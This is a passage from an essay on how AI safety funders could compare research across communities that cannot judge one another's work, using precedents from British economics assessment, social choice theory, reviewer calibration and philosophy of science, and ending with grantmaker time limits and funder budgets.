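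The grades cannot settle this, because mainstream economists ran the leading journals, sat on the panels and did most of the hiring. They would have rejected heterodox work whether it was bad or good in ways they could not recognise. Goldman would count their agreement as one opinion repeated many times. Outside evidence would be more useful. Heterodox economists often mention that several of them predicted the 2008 financial crisis while the mainstream missed it. This is some evidence in their favour, though it would be stronger if we also knew how many crises they predicted that never came.

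The 2014 rules banned panels from using journal lists, which offered a partial test of whether the lists were the problem. Stockhammer, Dammerer and Kapur (2017), in *The Research Excellence Framework 2014, Journal Ratings and the Marginalization of Heterodox Economics*, found that journal ratings and citation measures still explained 86–89% of the variation between universities' scores for economics publications, compared with 61% for politics and 59% for history. Half of the economics articles came from 19 journals. Economists thus share an unusually firm ranking of journals, and the ban did not stop it from influencing the assessors or the universities' choice of what to submit.

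This does not prove that the panel disobeyed the ban. Careful readers might agree with journal editors because both can recognise good work. The figures are also averages for whole universities, which hide disagreements about single articles. Stockhammer and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 publications sent to the business panel, in which only about half received the grade that a popular journal list would have given them.

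A change in the funding formula probably mattered as well. In 2008 a two-star publication, the third-highest grade, earned a seventh as much funding as a top-graded one, but after 2014 it earned nothing. Several heterodox journals had two stars or fewer on the popular list, so a university that trusted the list had no financial reason to submit articles from them. *An investigation into the role played by research assessment*, a study of economics teaching in the UK, reports that none of the universities created since 1992 submitted to the economics panel in 2014. It also links low scores to later withdrawal.

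But the narrowing does not seem to have damaged the United Kingdom's standing in economics. In *The Objective Measurement of World-Leading Research*, Oswald counted where 450 extremely influential economics articles came from. The United Kingdom produced 45 of them in 2001–2008 and 54 of a similar set in 2008–2014. The difference of nine articles could be chance, though, and citations largely record what mainstream economists find useful, so a field can do better on this measure while losing the people who would have questioned its dominant standard.

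### Documentation, authorship and money

The three standards differed in what they judged, who wrote them and what depended on them.

| | Political science | Machine learning | British economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the standard judged | Documentation | Importance, as accuracy on chosen tasks | Importance, as quality in the eyes of a panel |
| Who wrote or applied it | Journal editors; later, the users of each method | DARPA, then academics and companies | Mostly mainstream economists |
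| What depended on it | Publication in 27 journals; nothing directly on the later reports | Grants, then publication and careers | Most core research funding, and therefore jobs |

The two fields that narrowed were those in which a standard of importance controlled money and jobs. This weakly supports the idea that AI safety should share requirements for documentation and leave more of the judgement of importance to each community. The support is weak because both fields tied money to the standard of importance, so we can't tell whether the money or the standard mattered more. A documentation rule that decided who got grants might also narrow a field, particularly if some groups found it much easier to follow.

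Machine learning before 2012 gives the best reason to think that a strict standard of importance can coexist with several research programmes. DARPA awarded money through contests, yet different methods flourished for decades while reviewers also cared about theory and data efficiency. The lesson for a funder is probably to keep more than one measure of success and to check occasionally whether one programme can raise its score simply by spending more.

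Navaie's proposed code for AI safety mostly concerns documentation, so political science is the closest precedent. Researchers who handle details of dangerous attacks would face problems like those of people who interview dissidents, and the code already allows them to withhold material. Theorists might object to exemptions for the same reason the ethnographers did. If the normal requirement were a replicated experiment and a theorem counted as an exception, agent foundations would look like a programme that could not meet the field's standards. It would be better to ask each programme for some independent check and let the theorists decide what counts as a good check of a definition.

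AI safety has no professional association like the one in political science, and researchers who dislike a journal's rules can publish on a forum. Journals can therefore do less harm, but they are also less able to enforce standards. Funders have more influence. If the largest funders all required the same artifacts, a small group without other income could not avoid producing them, and its position would be closer to that of a British economics department.

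Benchmarks carry over well to some parts of AI safety and badly to others. Evaluators and researchers who work on current models already use them. A contest could show a grantmaker, for example, which of several methods best detects a model's lies in a fixed set of examples. Agent foundations has no agreed dataset, and nobody can yet score a governance proposal by its accuracy. If a funder compared all programmes by benchmark results, work in these two areas would lose before anyone considered whether it was right. Contests are therefore most useful between groups that accept the same task as a fair test.

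AI safety most resembles British economics in how judges get chosen. A funder who asked the most respected people in AI safety to nominate a panel might end up with members of the largest communities, who would sincerely prefer the kind of work they knew. An excluded group can apply elsewhere because AI safety has several funders, but this helps only if those funders don't all consult the same advisers. As long as funders make their own decisions, a rejection by the Alignment Journal should do much less damage than a low grade did to an economics department.

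All three cases attracted study because people were unhappy with what happened. A rule that everyone accepted would prompt no petition and give people little reason to write its history, so these cases probably exaggerate how often common standards cause trouble. Even in political science, authors who used statistics cooperated with Jacoby's checks, and hardly anyone complained. Participants also wrote several of the main accounts. Büthe and Jacobs chaired the deliberations they describe, and Lee wrote about the exclusion of his own school.

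AI safety funders could collect better evidence than any of these fields did. Before introducing a new requirement, a funder could record how many applications each community submits and how many grants it receives. Two years later, the funder could count again and ask people who had stopped applying why.

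## Whether local standards of merit can be combined into one

The standard of importance in British economics came mostly from one school. An AI safety funder might hope to do better by asking every research community for its opinion and combining the answers into one standard. The difficulty depends on which work each community can judge. If every community can assess all the work, they may still rank it differently, and the funder needs a fair way to combine the rankings. If each can assess only its own work, none can rank the whole field, and the funder has separate sets of scores without knowing whether a 9 from theorists means the same as a 9 from engineers.

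### Conflicting rankings

Suppose three communities each rank three programmes.

| Community | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | Agent foundations | Interpretability | Evaluations |
| Interpretability researchers | Interpretability | Evaluations | Agent foundations |
| Evaluators | Evaluations | Agent foundations | Interpretability |

Two of three communities prefer agent foundations to interpretability, two prefer interpretability to evaluations, and two prefer evaluations to agent foundations. The majority preference is therefore circular, even though each community's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. If the funder holds a knockout contest, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any programme win by saving it for the final round.

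The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule would not fully solve the problem. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, explains the four conditions that Arrow thought any reasonable rule should meet:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule produces a consistent overall ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter prefers X to Y, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
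- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no voter whose preference always prevails over everyone else's.

When there are at least three options, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four.

Independence is the condition that practical rules most often break. Suppose reviewers give two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three reviewers rank X first, Y second and Z third, while two rank Y first, Z second and X third. Y wins with seven points, against six for X and two for Z. If Z's applicants withdraw and each reviewer gives one point to the better of the remaining two, X wins by three to two, although no reviewer has changed their mind about X or Y. Under this rule, a programme could gain by encouraging a weak third group to apply.

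Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting among an odd number of communities gives a consistent ranking if they all agree on a line from the most theoretical programme to the most applied, and each prefers programmes closer to its own place on the line. A funder can also divide the money, and equal shares would be a sensible response to the circle in the example above. But to set unequal shares, the funder would need to know how much better one programme is than another, which rankings do not show.

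### Kuhn's criteria as voters

A single evaluator can face the same difficulty. Kuhn, the historian who introduced the idea of paradigms, listed five criteria by which scientists choose between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought two scientists could accept all five and still reasonably choose different theories because they weighted the criteria differently. He argued that there was no single correct algorithm for the choice.

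Okasha treats each criterion as a voter. Simplicity ranks the simpler theory higher, accuracy ranks the more accurate one higher, and the scientist has to combine the rankings. Arrow's four conditions look reasonable here too. For example, a theory that is better by every criterion should rank higher overall, and the choice between two theories should not depend on a third. Kuhn thought there were many acceptable algorithms and no way to choose between them, but if the conditions apply, Arrow's theorem implies that there are none.

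One way to avoid the impossibility result is to let a single criterion decide the ranking, as a strict empiricist might do with fit to the data. Okasha rejects this because real data contain errors, and a theory that fits every data point also fits the errors. A funder who used one benchmark to decide every grant would have a similar problem. Looking only for the best theory instead of a full ranking does not help much either, because similar impossibility results hold under fairly mild assumptions.

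Okasha prefers a way out that the economist Amartya Sen found for voting. Rankings leave out how strongly a voter prefers one option to another and give no way to compare one voter's gain with another's loss. Sen showed that including the strength of preferences is not enough, because those strengths must also be comparable between voters to some extent.

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Stegenga 2015) uses the example of two friends choosing a holiday to show why scores on different scales can't simply be added. Alexa gives France 1 and Germany 3, while Beth gives France 2 and Germany 1, so Germany wins by four points to three. But if one unit on Beth's scale represents three times as much pleasure as one on Alexa's, France wins by seven to six. The friends cannot tell which country is better for them until they know how their scales compare.

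Bayesian reasoning uses comparable numbers of the kind Okasha has in mind. It has two criteria: how probable a theory was before the evidence, and how probable the theory made the evidence. A Bayesian multiplies them:

Theory 1: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

Theory 2: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Theory 2 has the higher product. If its prior probability were 0.2 instead of 0.3, its product would fall to 0.10 and Theory 1's would be higher. In both cases, Theory 1 has the higher prior and Theory 2 fits the evidence better, so someone who knew only these rankings could not tell the cases apart.

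Stegenga doubts that scientists often have such numbers. A statistician can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes consist of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replied that he and Stegenga hardly disagreed, since he had claimed only that this way of avoiding Arrow's result works in some cases. He also pointed out that criteria do not need a common unit. If each has its own scale with a true zero and no negative values, one can compare a 10% loss of simplicity with a 15% gain in accuracy, which is enough to avoid the result.

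Multiplying the scores is one way to combine criteria so that the ranking doesn't depend on the units used for each. If X scores 4 and 3 on two criteria and Y scores 2 and 7, Y wins by 14 to 12. Doubling every score on the first criterion makes it 28 to 24, and Y still wins. For AI safety, the hard part would be finding a true zero for each criterion. An accuracy score may have one, but it is not obvious what zero insight would be, or whether one theorem contains twice as much insight as another.

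Michael Morreau challenged a different part of the argument. No new observation could change whether Copernicus's theory is simpler than Ptolemy's in a given respect, so a rule does not need to handle every conceivable ranking by simplicity. *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) illustrates this with a toy model of seven theories and two criteria. Arrow's first condition would require a rule to handle more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 can occur in the model.

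Okasha accepted that he had overlooked this, but denied that it removes the threat, because Arrow's conditions can also conflict over much smaller sets of rankings. Morreau himself proves a related theorem that still limits the choice in some of these cases. The economist John Weymark has partly settled one of them, showing that an acceptable rule exists if there are two criteria, neither allows ties, and only one has a fixed order. However, among any three theories, a single criterion alone decides how at least one pair ranks.

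Okasha concludes that several explanations may each be partly right: scientists often choose between only two theories, sometimes have more than rankings to go on, and may never meet the most awkward combinations. These explanations help a grantmaker less, since a grantmaker usually has more than two applications. Morreau's point is also weaker when the voters are communities, because evaluators could come to admire agent foundations next year, whereas the relative simplicity of two theories may never change. A grantmaker's best hope is therefore to get estimates of how much good each programme would do with more money, which give more information than rankings. The S-process, which some AI safety funders use to combine judgements, collects such estimates.

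### Grades in place of rankings

Reviewers who cannot give meaningful numbers can usually still grade a proposal as excellent, good or poor. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, argues that such grades are enough to avoid Arrow's result, provided everyone uses the same ordered scale for every criterion. A grade contains more information than a rank, because the best of three theories may be excellent or merely fair. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a similar solution.

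Infinitely many rules then satisfy Boyer-Kassem's versions of Arrow's conditions. He recommends Majority Judgment, which gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades around the median. A reviewer who exaggerates has less influence on a median than on an average.

But the result can depend on what the funder combines first. The following grades come from Boyer-Kassem's example, with proposals in place of theories:

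| Criterion | Proposal X: reviewers 1, 2, 3 | Proposal Y: reviewers 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour | Good, Good, Fair | Good, Good, Fair |
| Novelty | Good, Fair, Fair | Good, Fair, Good |
| Usefulness | Fair, Good, Fair | Fair, Fair, Fair |

Proposals X and Y each received four Goods and five Fairs, but the winner depends on the order in which the grades are combined. If each reviewer first reaches an overall verdict, X gets two Goods and a Fair, while Y gets one Good and two Fairs, so X wins. If the panel first agrees on a grade for each criterion, those totals are reversed and Y wins.

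Boyer-Kassem would have each reviewer reach an overall verdict before the panel combines them, unless the criteria have explicit definitions that everyone shares. That seems right for AI safety, where a theorist and an engineer may mean very different things by rigour. The disadvantage is that the panel can then say which proposal it preferred but cannot give collective reasons. Boyer-Kassem also notes that a funder, unlike a scientist who must choose what to work on, can support two proposals that excel in different ways without ranking them.

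A shared list of grades may hide different standards. In *Grading in Groups*, Morreau imagines two job candidates who have each taken two tests. Jack has two Bs and Jill has a B and a D, so Jack seems clearly better. But one marker gives a B for anything above 60%, while the other requires 85%. Jack may have scored 63% with the lenient marker and 88% with the strict one, while Jill scored 89% and 64%. Jill's total would then be higher, but an employer who saw only the grades could not know this.

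Getting judges to agree on what each grade means can make their collective choices worse. Lyon and Morreau (2017), in *The Wisdom of Collective Grading*, simulated panels that had to pick the best few items from a list, and found that panels with a common understanding of the grades sometimes did much worse than panels without one. This could happen if, for example, every judge calls a proposal good when it is worth more than 70 out of 100. Proposals worth 75 and 95 would then get identical grades, while a judge who required 90 would separate them.

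In those simulations every judge graded every item, so a strict judge was strict with everybody. When theorists grade only theory and engineers grade only experiments, a difference in strictness favours the more lenient group's work, and a funder who knows only the grades cannot detect the bias.

### Scores without a common scale

Suppose community A gives one of its own papers a 7, and community B gives one of its own a 9. A standard statistical model treats each score as a sum:

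score = value of the paper + generosity of the judge + noise.

If B's judges are as strict as A's, B's paper is better by two points. If they are four points more generous, it is worse by two. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly. In general, one can add any constant k to the value of all of B's papers and subtract k from the generosity of B's judges without changing a single predicted score:

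(value + k) + (generosity − k) = value + generosity.

More scores of the same kind would not help, because k could still take any value even if each community scored ten thousand of its own papers.

A bridging evaluator, who scores papers from both communities, can make their scores comparable. Suppose A's judges give A's paper a 7, B's judges give B's paper a 9, and the bridging evaluator gives the same papers a 6 and a 5. The evaluator is one point stricter than A's judges, so B's paper would get a 6 on A's scale, which makes A's paper slightly better. The funder can convert B's other scores to A's scale by subtracting three points.

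The weakness of this method is that it relies on one evaluator's judgment. If the evaluator misunderstood B's paper and should have given it a 7, B's 9 would correspond to an 8 on A's scale, and B's paper would be the better one. Every other paper from B would also rise by two points, including papers the evaluator never saw.

Ordinary carelessness averages out as the evaluator reads more. If every score contains independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator scores n papers from each community, the standard error of the conversion is

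2σ / √n.

If σ is one point, the error is about two points after one paper from each community and half a point after sixteen from each. A one-point lead based on a single pair of papers therefore means very little.

Reading more papers does not correct an evaluator's partiality. An evaluator who trained in A and still prefers its style might mark all of B's papers down by two points, and the conversion would be wrong by two points however many papers they read. More evaluators would help if their sympathies differed, so a funder should look for some who entered the overlap from A and some who entered it from B.

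### Connected panels

*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general condition for when such comparisons are possible. The condition concerns a network in which each judge and each paper is a dot, and a line joins each judge to every paper they scored. If the lines connect every dot to every other, directly or through other dots, there is a single best estimate of how all the papers compare. Only a constant added equally to every paper's value remains undetermined, and it doesn't affect their ranking. If the network falls into three separate pieces, each piece has its own undetermined constant, and the scores contain no information about how the pieces compare.

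Some panels try to make judges' scores comparable by shifting each judge's scores until all the judges have the same average. This works only if all the judges received equally good work. Applied to whole communities, the adjustment would assume that the average theory paper is as good as the average evaluation, but whether that is true is part of what the funder wanted to find out.

Calibration can help a lot when the network is well connected. MacKay and colleagues simulated 15 assessors who scored 3,000 items on a scale from 0 to 100. With two assessors per item, plain averages were wrong by about ten points. Correcting for each assessor's generosity reduced the error to roughly six points, and giving more weight to confident scores reduced it by about one more point. However, they generated the scores from their own model, so the test favored the method.

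Their second case, a university's internal grant competition, gave less clear results. Eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the top ten won grants. MacKay and colleagues altered the data for confidentiality but preserved its statistical properties. Using the method, they estimated that the most generous assessor scored work of the same quality about 43 points higher than the harshest did. Correcting for this and weighting the scores by confidence would have changed five of the ten winners. But the data did not clearly show which method was best, and only the top three proposals were reasonably certain to belong in the top ten. They conclude that the panel needed a better design from the start.

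A funder can easily act on this advice by sending some proposals to reviewers from two communities before any decision depends on their reviews. Weighting by confidence is riskier, because it gives overconfident reviewers more influence. A reviewer who claims a margin of error of five points counts four times as much as one who claims ten.

All these calculations also assume that the judges are trying to measure the same thing. One can convert Celsius into Fahrenheit because both measure temperature. If engineers score how much a result improves the supervision of current models, while theorists score how deeply it clarifies the idea of an agent, no correction will make their scores comparable. Papers that both sides have scored offer a partial test. If theorists give three papers 9, 8 and 6, and a bridging evaluator gives them 5, 4 and 2, the constant four-point difference suggests that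 the theorists are more generous. If the evaluator gives them 2, 7 and 5, the two sides are probably judging different qualities, or one of them cannot judge the work.

### Polanyi's overlapping neighbourhoods

Scientists compared work across fields long before anybody calibrated panels, and the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of how they do it in *The Republic of Science* (1962). In his account, no scientist can judge more than a small part of science, but each can judge some work in neighbouring fields. Experts in one specialty can therefore check the standards of the next, whose members can check the one after that. These overlapping neighbourhoods form chains that carry roughly the same standard of merit to fields as far apart as astronomy and medicine, without anyone having to judge the whole. Scientists take most of what they believe about distant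 fields on trust, at second hand.

Polanyi gave a similar explanation of how researchers divide up their work. If scientists had no news of one another's results, they would soon exhaust the problems they could see, and progress would stop. Instead, each scientist responds to what others have found, which *The Republic of Science* calls "coordination by mutual adjustment of independent initiatives". Polanyi compared this to people working on a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, where every piece one person fits shows the others what to try next.

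Experts whose knowledge overlaps form a connected network like MacKay's, but made of people. If Polanyi is right, AI safety does not need a supreme panel that understands everything, and a funder can rely on these experts instead. But he was describing mature natural sciences, where the overlaps already existed, and some of them are missing between mutually opaque communities in AI safety.

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought that universities tend to create gaps between disciplines. In a 1969 essay he compared an ideal science to the scales of a fish. Each specialist is narrow, but the specialties overlap, so together they cover everything. Departments prevent this by hiring and promoting people close to the centre of their discipline, which leaves few people working at the edges. Campbell wanted more people whose narrow specialty crossed a boundary between disciplines. He didn't think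 the remedy was to train scholars to master two whole disciplines, because hardly anyone can.

The same thing could easily happen in AI safety fellowships. If interpretability mentors pick the best interpretability applicants and control mentors pick the best control applicants, an applicant whose work falls between the two fields may be nobody's first choice. A programme could reserve a few places for fellows with mentors from two communities, perhaps a theorist and an evaluator who both work on how to test an agent's goals. Over several years this would produce people who can judge work from both communities.

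### Trade and conversation

People can also cooperate without sharing a standard. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, borrowed the idea of a trading zone from anthropology. Two peoples may exchange goods while disagreeing about what the goods mean, and they often develop a simplified language for trading. Galison found something similar in twentieth-century physics. At a radar laboratory at MIT during the Second World War, for example, theoretical physicists and radio engineers worked out simplified ways of representing circuits that both could calculate with, without either group having to adopt the other's whole way of thinking.

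A theorist and an engineer in AI safety could trade in this way over a monitoring system. They might agree that it must catch 99% of attacks of a certain type, even though the engineer treats that number as a product specification and the theorist treats it as an assumption in a proof. This work would be useful, but a funder could not use it to decide which of the two programmes deserved more money. People who trade only have to agree about what they exchange, so communities can share a busy trading zone without being able to judge how good each other's best work is.

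The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a skill that comes closer to judgement, the ability to talk about a field like an expert without being able to contribute to it. People usually learn it by spending a long time with the field's practitioners. Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades without doing any physics. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two picked Collins.

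This is encouraging for grantmakers, who might learn to question a theorist properly without proving any theorems. But it took Collins years to reach that level in one field, and a grantmaker may be responsible for six. Answering questions like an expert is also easier than judging a result that no expert has yet discussed. Somebody who learns a subject by talking with its practitioners will absorb their opinions about what is good, and if the practitioners are a clique, may pick up their mistakes too. A grantmaker who learns this way should also talk with the community's best-informed critics.

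### Long chains and shared prejudices

Polanyi's chains lose accuracy with distance. Suppose five communities form a chain with four links, and converting scores across each link typically introduces an error of one point. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error between the two ends is √4, or two points. If every link is wrong by a point in the same direction, the error is four points. This could happen if most bridging evaluators had moved from theoretical to applied work because they lost faith in theory, and so judged the more theoretical side of their link a little too harshly.

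A chain also breaks if one link disappears. Collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics researchers depends largely on a small number of prolific authors, and other parts of the field may depend on one or two people who could change jobs.

Extra links provide a check as well as a backup. Suppose evaluators who know both A and B find that B's judges are three points more generous than A's, and others find that C's are one point less generous than B's. Someone who knows both A and C should then find that C's judges are two points more generous than A's. If they find that C's judges are one point stricter than A's, at least one of the three comparisons is wrong.

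However, this check cannot detect a prejudice that everyone shares. If all the bridging evaluators undervalue B's papers by two points, B's judges will look two points more generous than they are in comparisons with both A and C. The two errors cancel around the loop, so the comparisons appear consistent. A funder could collect consistent opinions from many seemingly independent advisers and be wrong about B in every case. This is a serious possibility for an unpopular programme such as agent foundations. The only remedy is evidence that does not come from opinions, such as a prediction that comes true or a result that another community finds it needs.

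### Alvin Weinberg's criterion

Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed in 1963 that governments should rely on this kind of evidence when they choose between whole fields. In an article on criteria for scientific choice, he left it to a field's own members to judge whether the field was ready for progress and whether its researchers were competent. But he thought a field could not establish its importance by its own standards, and he complained that on expert panels the judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant were usually the same people. He would also assess a field's technological value, its social value and its scientific merit, which he judged by how much the field contributed to the sciences around it. He rated molecular biology highly on scientific merit and high-energy physics much lower, because the results of high-energy physics had so little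 bearing on the rest of science.

This criterion is attractive in a mutually opaque field because using a result is easier than judging the research behind it. Nuclear physicists, for example, could use string theorists' methods without having an opinion about quantum gravity. A funder could ask evaluators which interpretability tools they now rely on, or ask governance researchers which evaluations changed a draft rule. These people would gain nothing by flattering the other programme, and the funder could check their answers against what they did.

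The test has two important weaknesses, though. Contributions can take decades to appear, as they did when pure number theory became useful in cryptography, so the test undervalues young programmes and those with few neighbours. Its results also depend on which neighbours count, because a contribution is only as valuable as what the neighbour does with it. WebGPT contributed a great deal to ordinary AI development by leading to ChatGPT, but that does not make it good safety research.

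### The Super Collider

Physicists had a dispute of this kind before the US Congress over the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator planned for an 87-kilometre tunnel under Texas. Steven Weinberg, a particle theorist unrelated to the criterion's author, testified in favour of it. Philip Anderson, who later clashed with string theorists over metals, testified against it. Congress cancelled the project in 1993, after its estimated cost had risen from about $4 billion to more than $10 billion and the government had spent about $2 billion.

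Steven Weinberg argued that particle physics is more fundamental than other sciences because repeatedly asking why leads from chemistry to atoms and then to particles. Anderson replied that large collections of particles obey laws of their own, which nobody could have worked out from the laws of single particles, and that discovering these laws is just as fundamental. He also thought that the collider's results would have little effect on other research.

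Alvin Weinberg's criterion seems to favour Anderson. In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg explained that calling particle physics "fundamental" did not mean other fields needed it to make progress. Anderson's field had even contributed to particle physics. His work on superconductors in the early 1960s anticipated the mechanism that gives certain particles their mass, and one of the collider's main purposes was to find the particle associated with that mechanism.

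But the criterion does not settle the dispute, because Steven Weinberg could reject it. If particle physics explains why chemistry is possible, one might say that it illuminates neighbouring sciences more than any other science does, even if no chemist ever uses it. If neighbouring sciences must be able to use a contribution, the case for the collider is much weaker, although accelerators built for particle physics also gave biologists powerful X-ray sources. The answer depends on whether one counts explanations, usable results or instruments.

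The two men could follow each other's physics well enough, so a bridging evaluator would not have brought them to agree. They differed over what physics is for, and each man's answer favoured the kind of research he did. AI safety has similar disputes. A theorist may say that agent foundations explains why advanced AI would be dangerous, while a researcher who evaluates models asks what anyone has done with the explanation. A funder has to choose which of these to value, and announcing the choice would be more honest than presenting it as the output of a neutral formula.

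### Longino's norms for criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino offers a collective standard that avoids the question of what research is for. She thinks that a community's conclusions deserve trust when it handles criticism well, and sets out four norms, most fully in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002):

- The community has public places where people can criticise its methods, evidence and assumptions.
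- Its members respond to criticism, and change their views when they cannot answer it.
- It has publicly stated standards that critics can appeal to, and those standards are themselves open to criticism.
- People's arguments count equally whatever their status or power, although some people may know more than others.

These norms apply equally well to theorists and engineers. A grantmaker could also check some of them without technical knowledge. They could pick ten serious criticisms of each programme from the last three years and see whether anyone replied, or withdrew or weakened a claim. Leo Gao's reply to Neel Nanda's team, for instance, addressed the question of progress directly. A funder would have reason to worry about a group that met serious criticism with silence or contempt.

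Responsiveness, however, is hard to judge. A fluent reply may miss the point, and a short refusal to engage may be justified if the criticism rests on an error that experts have corrected many times. The norm about public standards is also hard to apply. An engineer might object that a theorem has not improved any real system, and a theorist could answer that it was never supposed to. Each appeals to a local standard that the other does not accept, so they have no shared basis for judging the criticism. And if the arguments of people who know more deserve more weight, somebody has to decide who those people are, which outsiders to an opaque community cannot easily do.

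The norms also don't measure how much a programme has achieved. A community could welcome critics, answer them carefully and revise its views for twenty years while working on a problem that makes no difference to anyone's safety, and a community that is rude to outsiders could still be right. Longino's norms are more useful as a minimum requirement than as a scale of merit. A funder has good reason to turn away a programme whose members never answer serious criticism, but most of the programmes competing for a grant will probably meet the requirement, and the funder will still have to choose between them.

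## What grantmakers have the time and knowledge to fund

A funder who has to choose between acceptable programmes needs time to look at them. The commenter on Byrnes's essay suspected that grantmakers have too little attention to spare for opaque work, so it goes unfunded by default. The argument has four premises:

1. Funders back work that they, or people they trust, can judge.
2. To judge work, a person needs either expertise in it or a referral from an expert they trust.
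3. Grantmakers do not have enough hours to investigate every proposal.
4. Opaque work takes more hours to judge than other work.

If all four hold, opaque work will tend to lose out whether or not it is good, even if nobody dislikes it.

Suppose a grantmaker has 600 hours. That is enough to investigate 60 ordinary proposals at 10 hours each, or 10 opaque ones at 60 hours each. If hours are the only limit, an opaque proposal deserves its investigation only when

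B_opaque / B_ordinary > 60 / 10 = 6,

where B is the benefit the grantmaker expects from an investigation, allowing for the chance that it ends in a rejection. The proposal has to look six times as valuable before anyone has examined it, when its value is hardest to see.

The required advantage is smaller if much of the time goes into learning the subject, which a grantmaker has to do only once. If 50 of the 60 hours are background reading, ten proposals from the same field take 150 hours, or 15 each, and an opaque proposal needs to be only 1.5 times as valuable. This is a good reason to put one person in charge of each opaque field and keep them there.

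The problem is worse for small grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. Over about 1,800 working hours, that is roughly $17,000 an hour, so a 60-hour investigation would have to produce a grant of about $1 million to match that rate. Theory groups often need much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $140,000 for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. At $17,000 an hour, those grants would justify about 15 and 8 hours of work. Grantmakers need not think this way, and Coefficient says it puts impact before how much money it moves. But a busy grantmaker will notice that 60 hours spent on a small theory grant could have gone into several large ones.

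A referral can replace most of these hours. If a grantmaker trusts an expert in the field, an hour's conversation with them may be enough. But a grantmaker who cannot judge the work will also struggle to know which experts to trust.

Some funders admit that they turn down good ideas for lack of time or understanding. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a small programme that funds many causes received 654 applications and funded 42. It declined some great ideas because its evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or sit in a queue because too few people were available. Neither account shows that opaque proposals were affected most, though the first comes close to showing this.

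### Who has the money

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through one organisation.

| Funder | AI safety grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
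| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | 1 |

These are rough estimates from public lists and announcements. Longview's 2026 figure, for example, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. SFF's 2025 figure includes other causes, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the share for AI at about 86%.

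Adding up the column would also count some money twice. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, pays for SFF's grants. He has offered another $10 million to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders share evaluators, if others match it. The announcement, Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), also lists about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, who with Cari Tuna provides most of Coefficient's money.

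According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. The table's higher figure for 2025 comes from Coefficient's public grant lists, which cover a slightly different set of work and leave out any grants it keeps private. The lists show 226 grants, averaging about $1.8 million.

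The 70 staff probably include many who do not investigate grants. In March 2026, Hazell made a quick, low-confidence estimate that there were 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. If 30 of them handle Coefficient's $1 billion, each is responsible for about $33 million.

Three years earlier, the limit seemed to be money rather than grantmakers' time. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post from July 2023 based mostly on word of mouth, reported that grantmakers had for years funded everything they found promising and had money left over, but had run short within a month or two. The difference matters to small, opaque programmes because a few theorists with low salaries may do well when grantmakers are short of money and look for benefit per dollar, but their low salaries hardly help when grantmakers are short of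 time.

### Grants that funders start themselves

Coefficient's grantmakers assess the proposals they receive, renew grants to existing organisations, and create new organisations. To create one, they identify a gap in the field, look for someone to fill it, and help that person start. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing proposals or renewing grants. Coefficient has shifted towards it because its grantmakers expect powerful AI soon and have not received good applications for many of the projects they think are missing.

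To free staff for this work, Coefficient closed its open call for AI governance proposals. It later launched Project Tailwind to find people who want to start ambitious AI safety organisations, especially staff at leading AI companies. Researchers with other kinds of proposals can still apply elsewhere. SFF and Lightcone Commons both accept applications all year for their next rounds, and Lightcone Commons' second set of recommendations is due around 23 January 2027.

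An open call lets strangers propose ideas the funder hadn't thought of, but funders who start projects themselves work from gaps they can already see. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gives examples of funder-started projects, including a scorecard for AI companies, more specialised auditors, and technology for verifying international agreements. The list includes no theoretical research, though this proves little because Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote it, works on governance. Still, a grantmaker who doesn't follow agent foundations is unlikely to notice that the field needs a better definition of agency.

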